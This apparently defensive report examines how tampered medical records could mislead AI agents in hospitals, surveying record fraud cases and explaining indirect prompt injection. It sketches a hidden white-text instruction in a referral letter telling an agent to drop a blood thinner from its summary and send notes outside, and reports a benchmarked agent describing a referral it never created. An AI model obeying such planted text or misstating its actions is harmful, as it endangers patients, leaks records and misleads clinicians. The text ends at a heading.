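# Tampered Medical Records as a Way to Attack AI Agents in Health Care

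## Medical records and the AI agents that read them

Tampering with a medical record means adding, changing or removing content so that the record misleads whoever relies on it. People have long done this to collect money, obtain drugs or cover up mistakes. Until recently, they misled other people, such as doctors, pharmacists and insurance clerks. Hospitals now also give their records to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them look things up and take actions as well as write text. An agent that reads a false entry may repeat it in a summary, base an order on it or use it to support a claim for payment.

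### What a record holds

Most care providers use an electronic health record (EHR), the software and data that hold a patient's notes, results, orders and received documents. Epic, an EHR vendor with 43.7% of the acute-care market, has more than 325 million patients in its systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

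Part of a record is coded data, such as diagnoses from a fixed list, laboratory values, and drug orders with a dose and a frequency. Programs can sort and compare these without processing prose. Much of the rest is free text, the notes that clinicians write after a visit or during a hospital stay. Records also include documents from elsewhere, such as referral letters and discharge summaries, which often arrive as scanned images. Software has to convert these images into text before a language model can search them. The remainder is X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, usually with a specialist's written report attached.

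Many notes follow the SOAP format, which the physician Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. Its four headings are Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. According to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, the clinician writes what the patient reports under Subjective, and what someone observed or measured under Objective, including vital signs, the physical examination and test results. Stomach pain that a patient reports is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. Under Assessment, the clinician uses this information to work towards a diagnosis and lists the alternatives, and under Plan, the clinician sets out further tests, drugs and referrals.

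Subjective and Objective entries are mostly findings, which report something observed or measured. Assessment and Plan contain clinical judgements, which are conclusions drawn from findings. However, StatPearls puts the review of other clinicians' documentation under Objective, so one doctor's conclusion can appear among the findings in the next doctor's note.

Software from different makers exchanges medical records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for health data. FHIR breaks a record into linked items of fixed types. An Observation carries a laboratory value or a blood pressure, a Condition carries a diagnosis, and a DocumentReference points to a note or a letter. An item can be correctly formatted and still contain false information. The types also have exact meanings that are easy to misread. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) points out that a MedicationRequest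 is a request for a drug and does not establish that anyone gave it to the patient. Similarly, an Observation with the status "entered-in-error" is not a negative result.

### How an agent handles a document

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text available to it at a given moment is its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the model's own output so far. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

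A long chart may not fit in the model's context, or may cost too much to process whole, so the software around the model fetches only the parts that seem relevant, which is called retrieval. Retrieval often works through tool calls. The model produces a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model can then make another call.

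Suppose a family doctor faxes a heart clinic a letter about a 72-year-old man with chest pain on exertion. An agent might deal with it like this:

1. The clinic's system files the fax as an image, and text-recognition software extracts the words.
2. The agent's software places the clinic's standing instruction (summarise the referral, propose next steps) in the model's context, together with the text of the letter.
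3. The model issues a tool call to find the patient by name and date of birth, then others for his diagnoses, current drug orders, recent laboratory results and earlier notes. Each answer joins the context.
4. The model writes a summary. If the letter mentions a blood thinner that is missing from the clinic's own medication list, the summary may flag the difference, or silently adopt one version.
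5. The model drafts an order for a scan of the coronary arteries.
6. A cardiologist reads the summary and signs, changes or discards the order.

By the fifth step, the clinic's instruction, a letter from outside and years of notes by various people are all in the same sequence of text. Before the cardiologist's review, no person or software checks the letter against anything outside the record, for example by calling the doctor whose name is on it.

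The amount of text these agents read matters too. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a chart-search agent that clinicians use at Duke University's hospitals. The median task used 0.63 million tokens among the heaviest users and 0.39 million among everyone else. A multi-step search probably sends some of the same text through the model repeatedly, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Still, few clinicians will reread everything that went into an answer that typically arrives in about 40 seconds.

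### What agents can read and write, and how well they do it

In *PhysicianBench* (2026), Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues at Stanford University tested agents on physicians' work and published the full list of 14 tools they gave the agents. Nine search a FHIR server, four create new entries on it, and one writes a file.

| Content | FHIR type | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date, contact details | Patient | Search |
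| Diagnoses on the problem list | Condition | Search |
| Laboratory results, vital signs, social history | Observation (three tools) | Search |
| Drug orders | MedicationRequest | Search and create |
| Completed procedures | Procedure | Search |
| Clinical notes | DocumentReference | Search |
| Tests and referrals | ServiceRequest | Search and create |
| Appointments | Appointment | Create |
| Messages to patients or staff | Communication | Create |
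| Plans and assessments | None (a text file) | Write |

An agent with these tools can prescribe, refer and send messages, but it cannot edit or delete an existing entry. It also has no tool for reading replies, so it cannot check with a patient or a colleague whether an entry is right.

The 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist a question, and the specialist reads the chart and replies in writing. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three of its attempts on 28% of tasks. On average across the models, about half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning and only an eighth concerned finding the data. Liu and colleagues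 looked more closely at the two leading models and found few plainly wrong conclusions. More often, the agent left out a dose or a monitoring plan, or described an order in its note but never placed it.

One published run shows several of these errors together. The task starts with a portal message from a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, who reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved her diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results, but took a raised renin level as a sign of primary adrenal insufficiency when she had the secondary form. It recommended fludrocortisone, which is not indicated in the secondary form and can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but did not create one. The run passed two of six checkpoints, according to Liu and colleagues' project page. Nobody had tampered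 with this record, and such errors are common enough that a bad order from an agent is weak evidence of tampering.

Those models date from the spring of 2026. Newer ones show a similar pattern on *KlinikeBench* (2026), by Fang, Li and colleagues, a set of 333 encounters with a simulated patient. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of the encounters but did everything the clinicians had specified in only 29.4%, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 24.3%. Models do better on simpler tasks. Stanford HAI reported that the best model at the time succeeded 70% of the time on an earlier Stanford benchmark, made up mostly of single lookups and single orders.

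The software around the model also affects how well an agent performs, and can make it worse. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) added tracking and verification steps to agents that handled insurance paperwork on a simulated portal. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 25% to 48% for Qwen3.7-Max and fell from 27% to 11% for GPT-5.4.

PhysAssistBench adds a patient whom the agent can question. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, built 324 sessions from real hospital records, each with four successive requests from a doctor. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on whole sessions in English, earning at least 60% of the scoring points on all four requests in 23.5% of sessions and at least 75% in 8.0%. All fourteen models did worse when the request required interviewing the patient than when the record was enough, by 26.4 points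 on average. This weakness matters for false records because asking the patient is one of the more obvious ways to check a doubtful entry.

### What is in use in late 2026

The products hospitals have deployed generally do less on their own than the agents in these benchmarks. Most produce drafts for a person to approve.

Note-taking software is the most familiar kind of agent. In February 2026, Epic released a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders from the conversation. By August, it was live in more than 70 specialties. Abridge, which also sells note-taking software, runs some of its features on general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, so experiments on general-purpose models are at least partly relevant to clinical products.

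Chart summaries matter more for tampering because they draw on what other people wrote. By February, clinicians were using Epic's summary feature over 16 million times a month, and by August more than 300 organisations had it. The summaries can include notes that arrive through Care Everywhere, Epic's network for exchanging records with other providers. Fierce Healthcare reports that 68% of users in an Epic survey said summaries with these notes showed them information they would not otherwise have found. That is useful, but it also means that doctors now read summaries of outside documents that no one at the hospital would have opened.

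Duke's Scout does similar work on request. Over 11 months, 2,635 people gave it 80,465 tasks. In a randomised trial, it cut the time for chart tasks by 37.6%, and a manual check of 187 of its claims found nothing fabricated. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, and it attaches a citation to each claim so that a clinician can open the source note. These citations guard against claims the model invents, but not against false information in the source note.

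Less has been published about agents that sort and act on incoming documents. Epic reported in March 2026 that The Christ Hospital uses its software to pick out incidental findings from radiology results and drive follow-up, and ECU Health has built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) gives the example of a fuller version, an agent with access to a patient's record that could process letters, arrange investigations and book consultations in a British general practice.

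More than 200 organisations also use Epic's software to automate billing codes, and some use it to draft appeals against insurers' refusals. Four health systems run real-time checks for prior authorization, the approval a provider must get from an insurer before it will pay for a treatment. Software has the most independence in prescribing. State-approved pilots in Utah let it renew some prescriptions and issue others.

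Other systems are still research projects. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the live record database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, but tested it on only six tasks and eight patients. The benchmark agents that place orders without anyone countersigning them run on test servers. The gap between research and hospital use may narrow soon, since Epic plans to make Agent Factory, a platform that lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code, widely available in 2027.

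### Attack surface and threat model

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can insert, change or extract data. For an ordinary hospital program, that means log-in pages, network connections and staff accounts. For an agent, it also includes every document and data field that can end up in the model's context. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) name imported clinical notes and external documents as places where someone could plant instructions for the model, a technique called prompt injection.

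A medical record is an unusual input for software that takes actions, because it has many authors. Patients contribute through portal messages and, at some Epic sites, through a chat with an AI assistant before the visit, which helps set the list of topics for the doctor. Outside clinics, laboratories, billing staff and note-drafting software also add material, and clinicians copy old notes into new ones. Organisations on Epic exchanged 9 billion records in a single year. Any of this text can influence a medical order. In a bank's payment system, by contrast, the transfer order comes from an account holder who has logged in, and nothing the customer types in the reference line can change the amount.

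Agents also have instructions to rely on the chart. The standing prompt in PhysicianBench tells the model to "base your clinical reasoning on the actual patient data retrieved", which is sensible advice when the danger is a model that makes things up. Liu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.5's lead to its fidelity to the chart, which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted. If the chart were falsified, a model that followed it this closely would base its plan on false information.

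How much this matters depends on who is attacking. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can change, what they want and what they cannot do. Duke's security review of Scout tested whether protected information could leave the organisation or cross from one patient to another, and whether anyone could get the model to produce overtly harmful content. Those tests suit an attacker who types prompts or wants to steal data. Different tests are needed for a patient who uploads a forged letter from a specialist to obtain opioids but cannot change the hospital's own notes, and for an employee who can rewrite those notes to hide a mistake but cannot erase the log of the change.

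## Documented forms of record fraud and tampering

People have falsified medical records by inventing whole courses of treatment, adding diagnoses, rewriting entries after a patient came to harm, and getting care under someone else's name. More recently, several companies have been accused of sending worthless documents through exchange networks. Anyone who wants to mislead an AI agent will probably start with methods that already work on people, so these schemes are a good guide to what agents will encounter.

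Some of the cases ended in a conviction or an admission, some were settled with no finding of liability, and others are still in court.

### Invented services

Health Care Solutions Network ran mental health centres in Florida that offered intensive day treatment. Between 2004 and 2011, it billed about $63 million to Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Much of this treatment was unnecessary, and some never took place. In 2013, a federal jury in Miami convicted Wondera Eason, the company's director of medical records, of conspiracy to commit health care fraud. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, Eason oversaw the alteration, fabrication and forgery of thousands of documents, many of which staff wrote weeks or months after the patient's admission.

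The false notes were written to justify the bills to the two insurance programmes. An insurer sees documents, not patients, so a therapy note that matches the bill and the treatment plan looks legitimate even if one office made up all three. An AI agent that checks a chart only for contradictions would miss the fraud for the same reason. The false entries also stay in the file after the insurer has paid, and a later reader may mistake invented psychiatric treatment for part of the patient's history.

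### Diagnoses added to raise payment

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest health systems in the United States, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had added invalid diagnoses to patients' records. The case concerned Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly sum for each Medicare patient they cover. The sum is higher for sicker patients, based on the diagnosis codes that insurers submit. A diagnosis counts only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected care at that visit.

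Kaiser broke these rules in California and Colorado from 2009 to 2018, according to the allegations in the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2026). The alleged method had several steps:

1. Kaiser searched patients' past histories for diagnoses that it had not yet submitted for payment.
2. It sent doctors "queries" urging them to add these diagnoses to the notes of earlier visits.
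3. The doctors did so through addenda, which are dated additions to an existing note, often months after the visit and sometimes more than a year after.
4. Kaiser submitted the diagnoses to Medicare as if the doctor had dealt with them at the visit.

The government also alleged that Kaiser set targets for individual doctors and facilities, linked bonuses to those targets, and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors. According to the complaint, Kaiser added roughly half a million diagnoses, which brought in about $1 billion in improper payments, as KFF Health News reported in *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* (2026).

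The settlement did not determine liability, and Kaiser did not admit any, as Bloomberg noted in *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026). Part of the case came from two former employees, Ronda Osinek and James Taylor, who sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The whistleblowers' share was $95 million.

Many of the added diagnoses may well have been true, since Kaiser allegedly took them from the patients' histories. The alleged falsehood was that a doctor had considered them at a particular visit. Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a sprained ankle in March, and in November the doctor adds an old diagnosis of vascular disease to the March note. Even if she once had the disease, an agent that reads the note could conclude that a doctor assessed it in March and found it active, and might then recommend a drug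 or a scan. The addendum carries the right doctor's real signature, so nothing about its origin would look wrong.

Other organisations besides Kaiser have settled similar claims. Cigna, another insurer, paid $172 million in 2023, according to Bloomberg. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $541.5 million settlement with a Florida provider group, also over allegedly invalid diagnosis codes, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement*.

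### Entries altered after harm to a patient

Doctors and nurses sometimes change records to hide mistakes, but the best-documented case involves murder. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed patients with injections of diamorphine and then edited their records to make the deaths look natural. On the afternoon that Winifred Mellor, aged 73, died in May 1998, Shipman added entries to her computer record and dated them months earlier to give her a false history of chest pain. He then certified that she had died of heart disease, and her family and the official who registered the death relied on his word.

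Shipman did not realise that the surgery's software stored the actual time of each entry as well as the date he typed. Police examined the computer after the daughter of Kathleen Grundy, another victim, challenged a will that Shipman had forged. In January 2000, a jury convicted him of 15 murders and of forging the will. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later concluded that he had killed at least 215 patients.

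The false entries were findings, recording symptoms a patient had supposedly reported to her doctor. The symptoms were medically ordinary and plausible for her age, and the only person who could have denied them was dead. The hidden time of entry exposed the fraud, which nothing in the text of the notes could have done. An agent does not see that time if its tools return only the text and the date on the note.

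### Charts mixed by medical identity theft

In medical identity theft, someone gets care in another person's name. Hospital staff then record the impostor's condition accurately, but in the victim's chart.

BusinessWeek described one such case in 2007. Lind Weaver, who lived in Florida, received a hospital bill for the amputation of her right foot, though she still had both feet. An impostor had used her identity, and Weaver had to dispute the bill. About a year later, when she was in hospital for a hysterectomy, a nurse looked at her chart and asked which drugs she took for diabetes, which she did not have. The impostor's medical history had stayed in her record even after she showed that the operation was not hers.

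Weaver was awake and could correct the nurse, but an unconscious patient could not, and a wrong entry for diabetes, blood type or allergies can lead directly to the wrong treatment. An agent that only reads the chart similarly gets no correction from the patient. Even a tool for questioning patients might not help much, because the models tested by Du and colleagues were weak at interviews.

In this case, entries were linked to the wrong person, which did not require anyone to write a false sentence. The laboratory values came from a real blood sample, and the operation took place. A check on the wording of the notes, or on whether the hospital wrote them, would therefore find nothing wrong.

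### Documents planted through exchange networks

In January 2026, Epic sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects health care businesses to national networks for exchanging records. The dispute is mostly about taking records, but the plaintiffs also allege that some of the companies involved put worthless documents into the networks. That allegation is the closest thing to a public case of outsiders planting material in strangers' charts.

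#### The allegations

The networks run under two sets of rules, Carequality and TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement). A member that needs records to treat a patient can request them from other members, who must answer automatically and in real time. Companies such as Health Gorilla vet the organisations they connect. *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (2026), published in the health data newsletter Health API Guy, describes Epic's complaint, which alleges that anyone who gets past this vetting has almost unlimited access to the records of thousands of providers.

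Epic filed the suit in a federal court in California on January 13, together with OCHIN, which supplies health software, and three health systems: Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health Care. They allege that Health Gorilla's clients posed as providers, took nearly 300,000 patient records from organisations that use Epic, and used the records for other purposes, such as finding potential claimants for mass lawsuits and marketing them to law firms. The plaintiffs say the companies hid behind shell entities, fictitious websites and sham National Provider Identifiers, the numbers that identify US health care providers.

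The allegations about RavillaMed, which offers to manage chronic illness, are the most detailed. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (2026) reports that RavillaMed allegedly obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending back far fewer. The imbalance looked suspicious because a clinic that treats patients produces and shares its own notes.

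In *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants added clinically useless material to health data networks to make it look as if they were treating patients. Healthcare Dive reported in January that the documents RavillaMed shared allegedly contained no evidence of treatment by a clinician but repeated earlier diagnoses of kinds that often feature in lawsuits. A case summary by the Sequoia Project, a non-profit that works on health data exchange, calls the material "junk data".

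The complaint warns that such documents put patients at risk and waste clinicians' time, according to TechTarget's *Epic, health systems file lawsuit alleging HIE exploitation* (2026). Press accounts of the complaint do not mention any patient who was harmed. If the allegation is true, an agent that summarizes both an original record and a later document repeating its diagnosis could report that two providers had diagnosed the same illness, when the second had only copied the first and never met the patient. The agent could also mistake an old diagnosis for a current one because it appears in a recent document.

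#### The denials

Health Gorilla rejected the allegations. It said it suspended the connections in question and began an investigation as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns. It also accused Epic of using the courts to limit competition and restrict access to data. LlamaLab, another defendant, said it had never sold patient data.

In February, Health Gorilla asked the court to dismiss the case, and RavillaMed and LlamaLab filed a separate motion. Health Gorilla argued that it did not actually know of any wrongdoing. According to HealthLeaders, Epic replied that this was no excuse because Health Gorilla had a duty to know why its clients were taking the data. Health Gorilla also said that the dispute was about how the networks govern themselves, and that the plaintiffs had bypassed the networks' procedures for resolving disputes.

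#### GuardDog's admission

GuardDog Telehealth, a client of Health Gorilla, settled on March 13. In an agreed judgment, it admitted that it had planned to manage chronic illness and monitor patients remotely, but that this "did not happen". Instead, it had requested, reviewed and summarised records for law firms, obtaining them "by asserting a treatment purpose", according to Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026). GuardDog added that it had believed this was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about its business.

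The court entered the judgment on March 20, according to Open Minds' *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality* (2026). The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through TEFCA or Carequality and requires it to delete the health information it took from them. GuardDog paid no damages, and the claims against the other defendants remain, as Health API Guy reported.

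Days after the settlement, GuardDog's co-owner Justine Hanna said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that GuardDog had always told Health Gorilla its services were for treatment, "and they were". Hanna also said that the patients had authorised the requests. These statements are hard to reconcile with the company's admission in court. Health Gorilla pointed out that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about any other use of the records.

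The admission is good evidence that a company could get patients' records by claiming to treat them. It does not support the allegation about junk documents, because it covers only what GuardDog requested and passed on.

#### The dropped claims against SelfRx

Epic alleged that SelfRx, a company that managed chronic conditions and closed in 2025, took more than 100,000 records. In June 2026, SelfRx's founder, Martin Hensel, swore that the company had requested records for 21 patients and received fewer than 100 records, covering 15 of them. "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records," Hensel wrote. The plaintiffs then dropped their claims against SelfRx. Healthcare Dive reported that, according to Health Gorilla, the dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again.

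Epic still maintains that someone took the records. In its updates on the case, it says the requests used SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. Hensel said SelfRx had worked with a data broker called Unit 387 but had not authorized Unit 387 or Health Gorilla to request records on its behalf. GuardDog similarly complained that Unit 387 had posed as GuardDog's predecessor company to request records without its knowledge. Unit 387 is also a defendant, and Healthcare Dive could not reach it for comment.

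If Hensel is right, a name in the network's directory did not reliably show who was asking. An agent that trusts a letter because it arrived under a listed provider's name is also relying on that directory.

#### Where the case stands

The Sequoia Project lists the case as pending, with a permanent injunction against GuardDog and a voluntary dismissal of SelfRx. The court scheduled an April 23 hearing on Health Gorilla's motion to dismiss, and the company was still contesting the case in June. Neither the injunction nor the dismissal establishes that anyone planted a document, so that remains an allegation.

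### Paid advice inside the record software

In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a company that supplied record software to doctors' offices, admitted that it had sought and received kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in exchange for an alert meant to increase prescriptions. The alert was part of the software's clinical decision support, a feature that compares a patient's data with a set of rules and alerts the doctor when a rule applies. The scheme changed what the software recommended without altering patients' notes. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

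The manufacturer paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for the opioid alert. According to the Justice Department, the manufacturer's marketing staff helped design it. The alert displayed a question about the patient's pain, followed by a list of treatments that included opioids. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that the alert had appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer at first, but Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

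The civil settlement also covered similar arrangements with other drug companies. Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and, in some cases, draft its wording. Unlike the claims about the opioid scheme, these remained allegations when the company settled.

An alert like this can work from an accurate chart and still give bad advice. The doctor sees the recommendation in the same window as the patient's data and cannot easily tell who paid for it. An agent's standing instructions also determine what the software does with an accurate record. Practice Fusion is therefore a useful precedent for agents, though the change came from the vendor and its sponsor rather than from an outsider.

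### Altered laboratory messages and scans

In *Pestilential Protocol*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Christian Dameff, Maxwell Bland and colleagues showed that an attacker inside a hospital's network could change test results on their way to the record. They built a test network and intercepted messages between laboratory equipment and a record system. The messages used an older version of HL7, the family of standards that includes FHIR, and had no encryption or check on the sender. The researchers changed normal blood results so that a healthy patient appeared to have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Treating that patient with insulin could have been fatal.

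A year later, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues did something similar with CT scans in *CT-GAN* (2019), training a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. When the researchers told them about the tampering and showed them another set, the radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours and missed 87% of the removals. With permission, the team also connected a small device to a hospital's scanner network and intercepted real scans, which the hospital was sending without encryption.

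Both attacks require access to the hospital's network, which a patient forging a letter doesn't need. Researchers have since built detectors for altered scans, including one from members of Mirsky's group in 2024, and hospitals can encrypt the connections, but the old laboratory messages are still common. No well-known attack on real patients resembles either demonstration, so there is much less evidence of real-world use than there is for billing fraud. AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce since 2019.

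### Why fraud totals do not count false records

Every year, the Justice Department announces a large group of health care fraud cases. The 2026 announcement covered charges against 455 defendants, including 90 doctors and other licensed medical professionals, and over $6.5 billion in alleged false claims, according to the department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026). One scheme, apparently among those newly charged, accounted for over $3.7 billion of that amount.

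The $6.5 billion figure counts claims, which are requests for payment and not record entries, so it doesn't measure how much false information is in medical records. Some false claims have no corresponding chart. In a 2025 case, prosecutors alleged that a criminal group had used the stolen identities of over a million Americans to bill Medicare $10.6 billion for urinary catheters and other equipment. The alleged scheme did not require the group to write any clinical notes in a hospital's system. Claims also don't measure how much money was paid, since Medicare stopped nearly all of its own payments in that scheme.

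In other cases, the record is true but the claim is still false. For example, if a clinic pays a broker for sending it patients, its claims can be illegal even though it treated the patients and recorded their care accurately.

The amount of money each false entry brings in also varies. The figures in the complaint against Kaiser average about $2,000 for each added diagnosis. At that rate, $6.5 billion would correspond to more than three million false diagnoses. But a single invented course of an expensive drug could bring in as much as dozens of false diagnoses, and one false diagnosis can raise the payments an insurer receives for a whole year.

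Some of the most dangerous tampering never produces a false claim. Shipman was not trying to defraud an insurer when he invented a history of chest pain, and an employee who deletes a missed test result may not change the bill. Prosecutors also count only the schemes they find and choose to charge. The figures show that large-scale fraud is common enough to occupy hundreds of prosecutors and investigators, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a given chart is to contain a false entry.

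### The forms compared

| Form and case | Who wrote the content | What it changed | Who relied on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented services: Health Care Solutions Network | Staff under the records director | Notes of treatment that patients did not need or never received | Medicare and Medicaid | Records director convicted in 2013 |
| Added diagnoses: Kaiser Permanente | Doctors, allegedly under pressure from Kaiser | Notes of past visits, through late addenda | Medicare | $556 million settlement in 2026; no finding of liability |
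| Entries altered after harm: Harold Shipman | The patient's own doctor | Backdated symptoms of heart disease | The family and the official who registered the death | Convicted of murder in 2000 |
| Charts mixed by identity theft: Lind Weaver | Hospital staff, about an impostor | Diabetes and an amputation in the wrong person's chart | The hospital's billing office and a nurse | Weaver corrected the nurse in person |
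| Planted documents: Epic v. Health Gorilla | Companies allegedly posing as providers | Shared records, through documents with no real treatment in them | Other providers on the networks, allegedly | Pending; GuardDog admitted misusing record requests, not planting documents |
| Paid prescribing advice: Practice Fusion | The software vendor, with a drug company | Alerts shown beside patients' records | Doctors | Opioid kickbacks admitted; $145 million settlement in 2020 |
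| Altered laboratory messages: Dameff and colleagues | Researchers | Blood results on a test network | No one; a demonstration | Attack worked in 2018 |
| Altered CT scans: Mirsky and colleagues | Researchers | Signs of lung cancer, added or removed | Three radiologists in an experiment | Most altered scans fooled them in 2019 |

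## How a hidden instruction differs from a false statement

Record fraud usually works by making someone believe something false. A tampered document can mislead an AI agent in the same way, but it can also contain instructions to the agent that a person reading the same page would ignore or never see.

### Four kinds of tampered content

A false finding is a symptom or measurement that nobody observed, or an altered version of one that somebody did. An unsupported clinical judgement is a conclusion that the findings do not justify. An embedded instruction is text written to tell the software reading the document what to do. A false label of origin credits content to a person or organisation that did not produce it.

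The family doctor's letter to the heart clinic about the 72-year-old man with chest pain can show the difference. In the true version, he has had a tight chest on stairs for about a year. It passes when he rests and has not got worse. He takes a blood thinner, and his latest blood test put his kidney function at 28 (90 or more is normal). His doctor suspects stable angina, which is chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, and asks the clinic to see him and consider a scan. The kidney result matters because the usual CT scan of these arteries needs an injected dye that can harm weak kidneys.

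Suppose someone tampers with this letter in one of four ways:

- They swap the digits of the kidney result, so that 28 becomes 82. This is a false finding.
- They leave the symptoms and results alone but change the diagnosis to unstable angina, an emergency in which the pain is getting worse or comes on at rest. The letter now contains an unsupported judgement.
- They leave every medical statement true and add an embedded instruction in white type on the white page. It tells the software to leave the blood thinner out of its summary and to send the man's other notes to an outside address.
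- They keep the medical content but put it under the letterhead and signature of a hospital cardiologist who has never met the man, which is a false label of origin.

| Version of the letter | What a clinician sees | What an agent might do | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | A referral with a worrying kidney result | Flag the result and suggest a test without the dye | Nothing to catch |
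| False finding | A referral with good kidney function | Draft an order for the scan with the dye | The laboratory's own report, or a new blood test |
| Unsupported judgement | A diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms | Repeat the diagnosis and suggest urgent invasive tests | Comparing the diagnosis with the symptoms in the same letter |
| Embedded instruction | The true letter | Omit the blood thinner and send out the notes | Comparing the text the software extracted with the visible page; blocking messages to outside addresses |
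| False label of origin | A letter from a specialist who seems to have assessed the man | Report that a cardiologist has already seen him | Calling the named cardiologist on a number from another source |

A check that catches one kind of tampering can miss another. Comparing the letters with the laboratory's report would expose the swapped digits, but the letter with the hidden instruction would pass, because everything it says about the patient is correct. Of the four, a careful reader could spot only the unsupported diagnosis from the letter alone, and that would not prove tampering, since honest doctors sometimes write poor diagnoses.

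White type in the letter survives in a PDF but not on a fax, so an attacker who had to use a fax would need small or faint print that the clinic's text-recognition software could still read.

### Why a model can obey a document

A model can obey a letter because it receives the letter and the clinic's instruction as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that models process this text without separating data from instructions. One example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may follow a sentence that reads like an instruction even when it comes from the letter rather than the clinic.

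In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will find it while working for someone else. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the web page open in a user's browser, and it followed instructions that they had hidden on that page. Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, since the model could work out the steps itself.

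Indirect prompt injection most obviously takes the form of an embedded instruction, but researchers also use the term for planted text that persuades a model without explicitly instructing it.

Engineers have solved similar problems in older systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so people could get free calls by whistling the right tones into a phone. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that the problem lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches to send control commands on a separate channel. Databases had the same weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary form field, such as the box for a name. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text as data that the database never runs as a command.

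David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. Developers can mark outside text as data, screen documents for suspicious phrases, or train a model to put the operator's instructions first. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still has only a learned tendency to keep data and instructions apart, and an attacker can keep rewording a blocked phrase. Some parts of a medical record have firmer protection. A field that accepts only numbers can hold a false potassium level but not a written instruction.

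This weakness is dangerous because the agent has access that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own on their behalf. Whoever tampered with the referral letter cannot open the man's other notes, but the clinic's agent can.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. The writer of a web page may decide what the page says, but not what a visitor's agent does next. Similarly, a family doctor may report symptoms and ask for an appointment, but has no authority over what the clinic's software leaves out of a summary. The writer's authority is a better test than whether the text is hidden or phrased as a request. Referral letters contain many legitimate requests, and an agent that ignored them all could not process a referral.

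### How injection compares with conventional fraud

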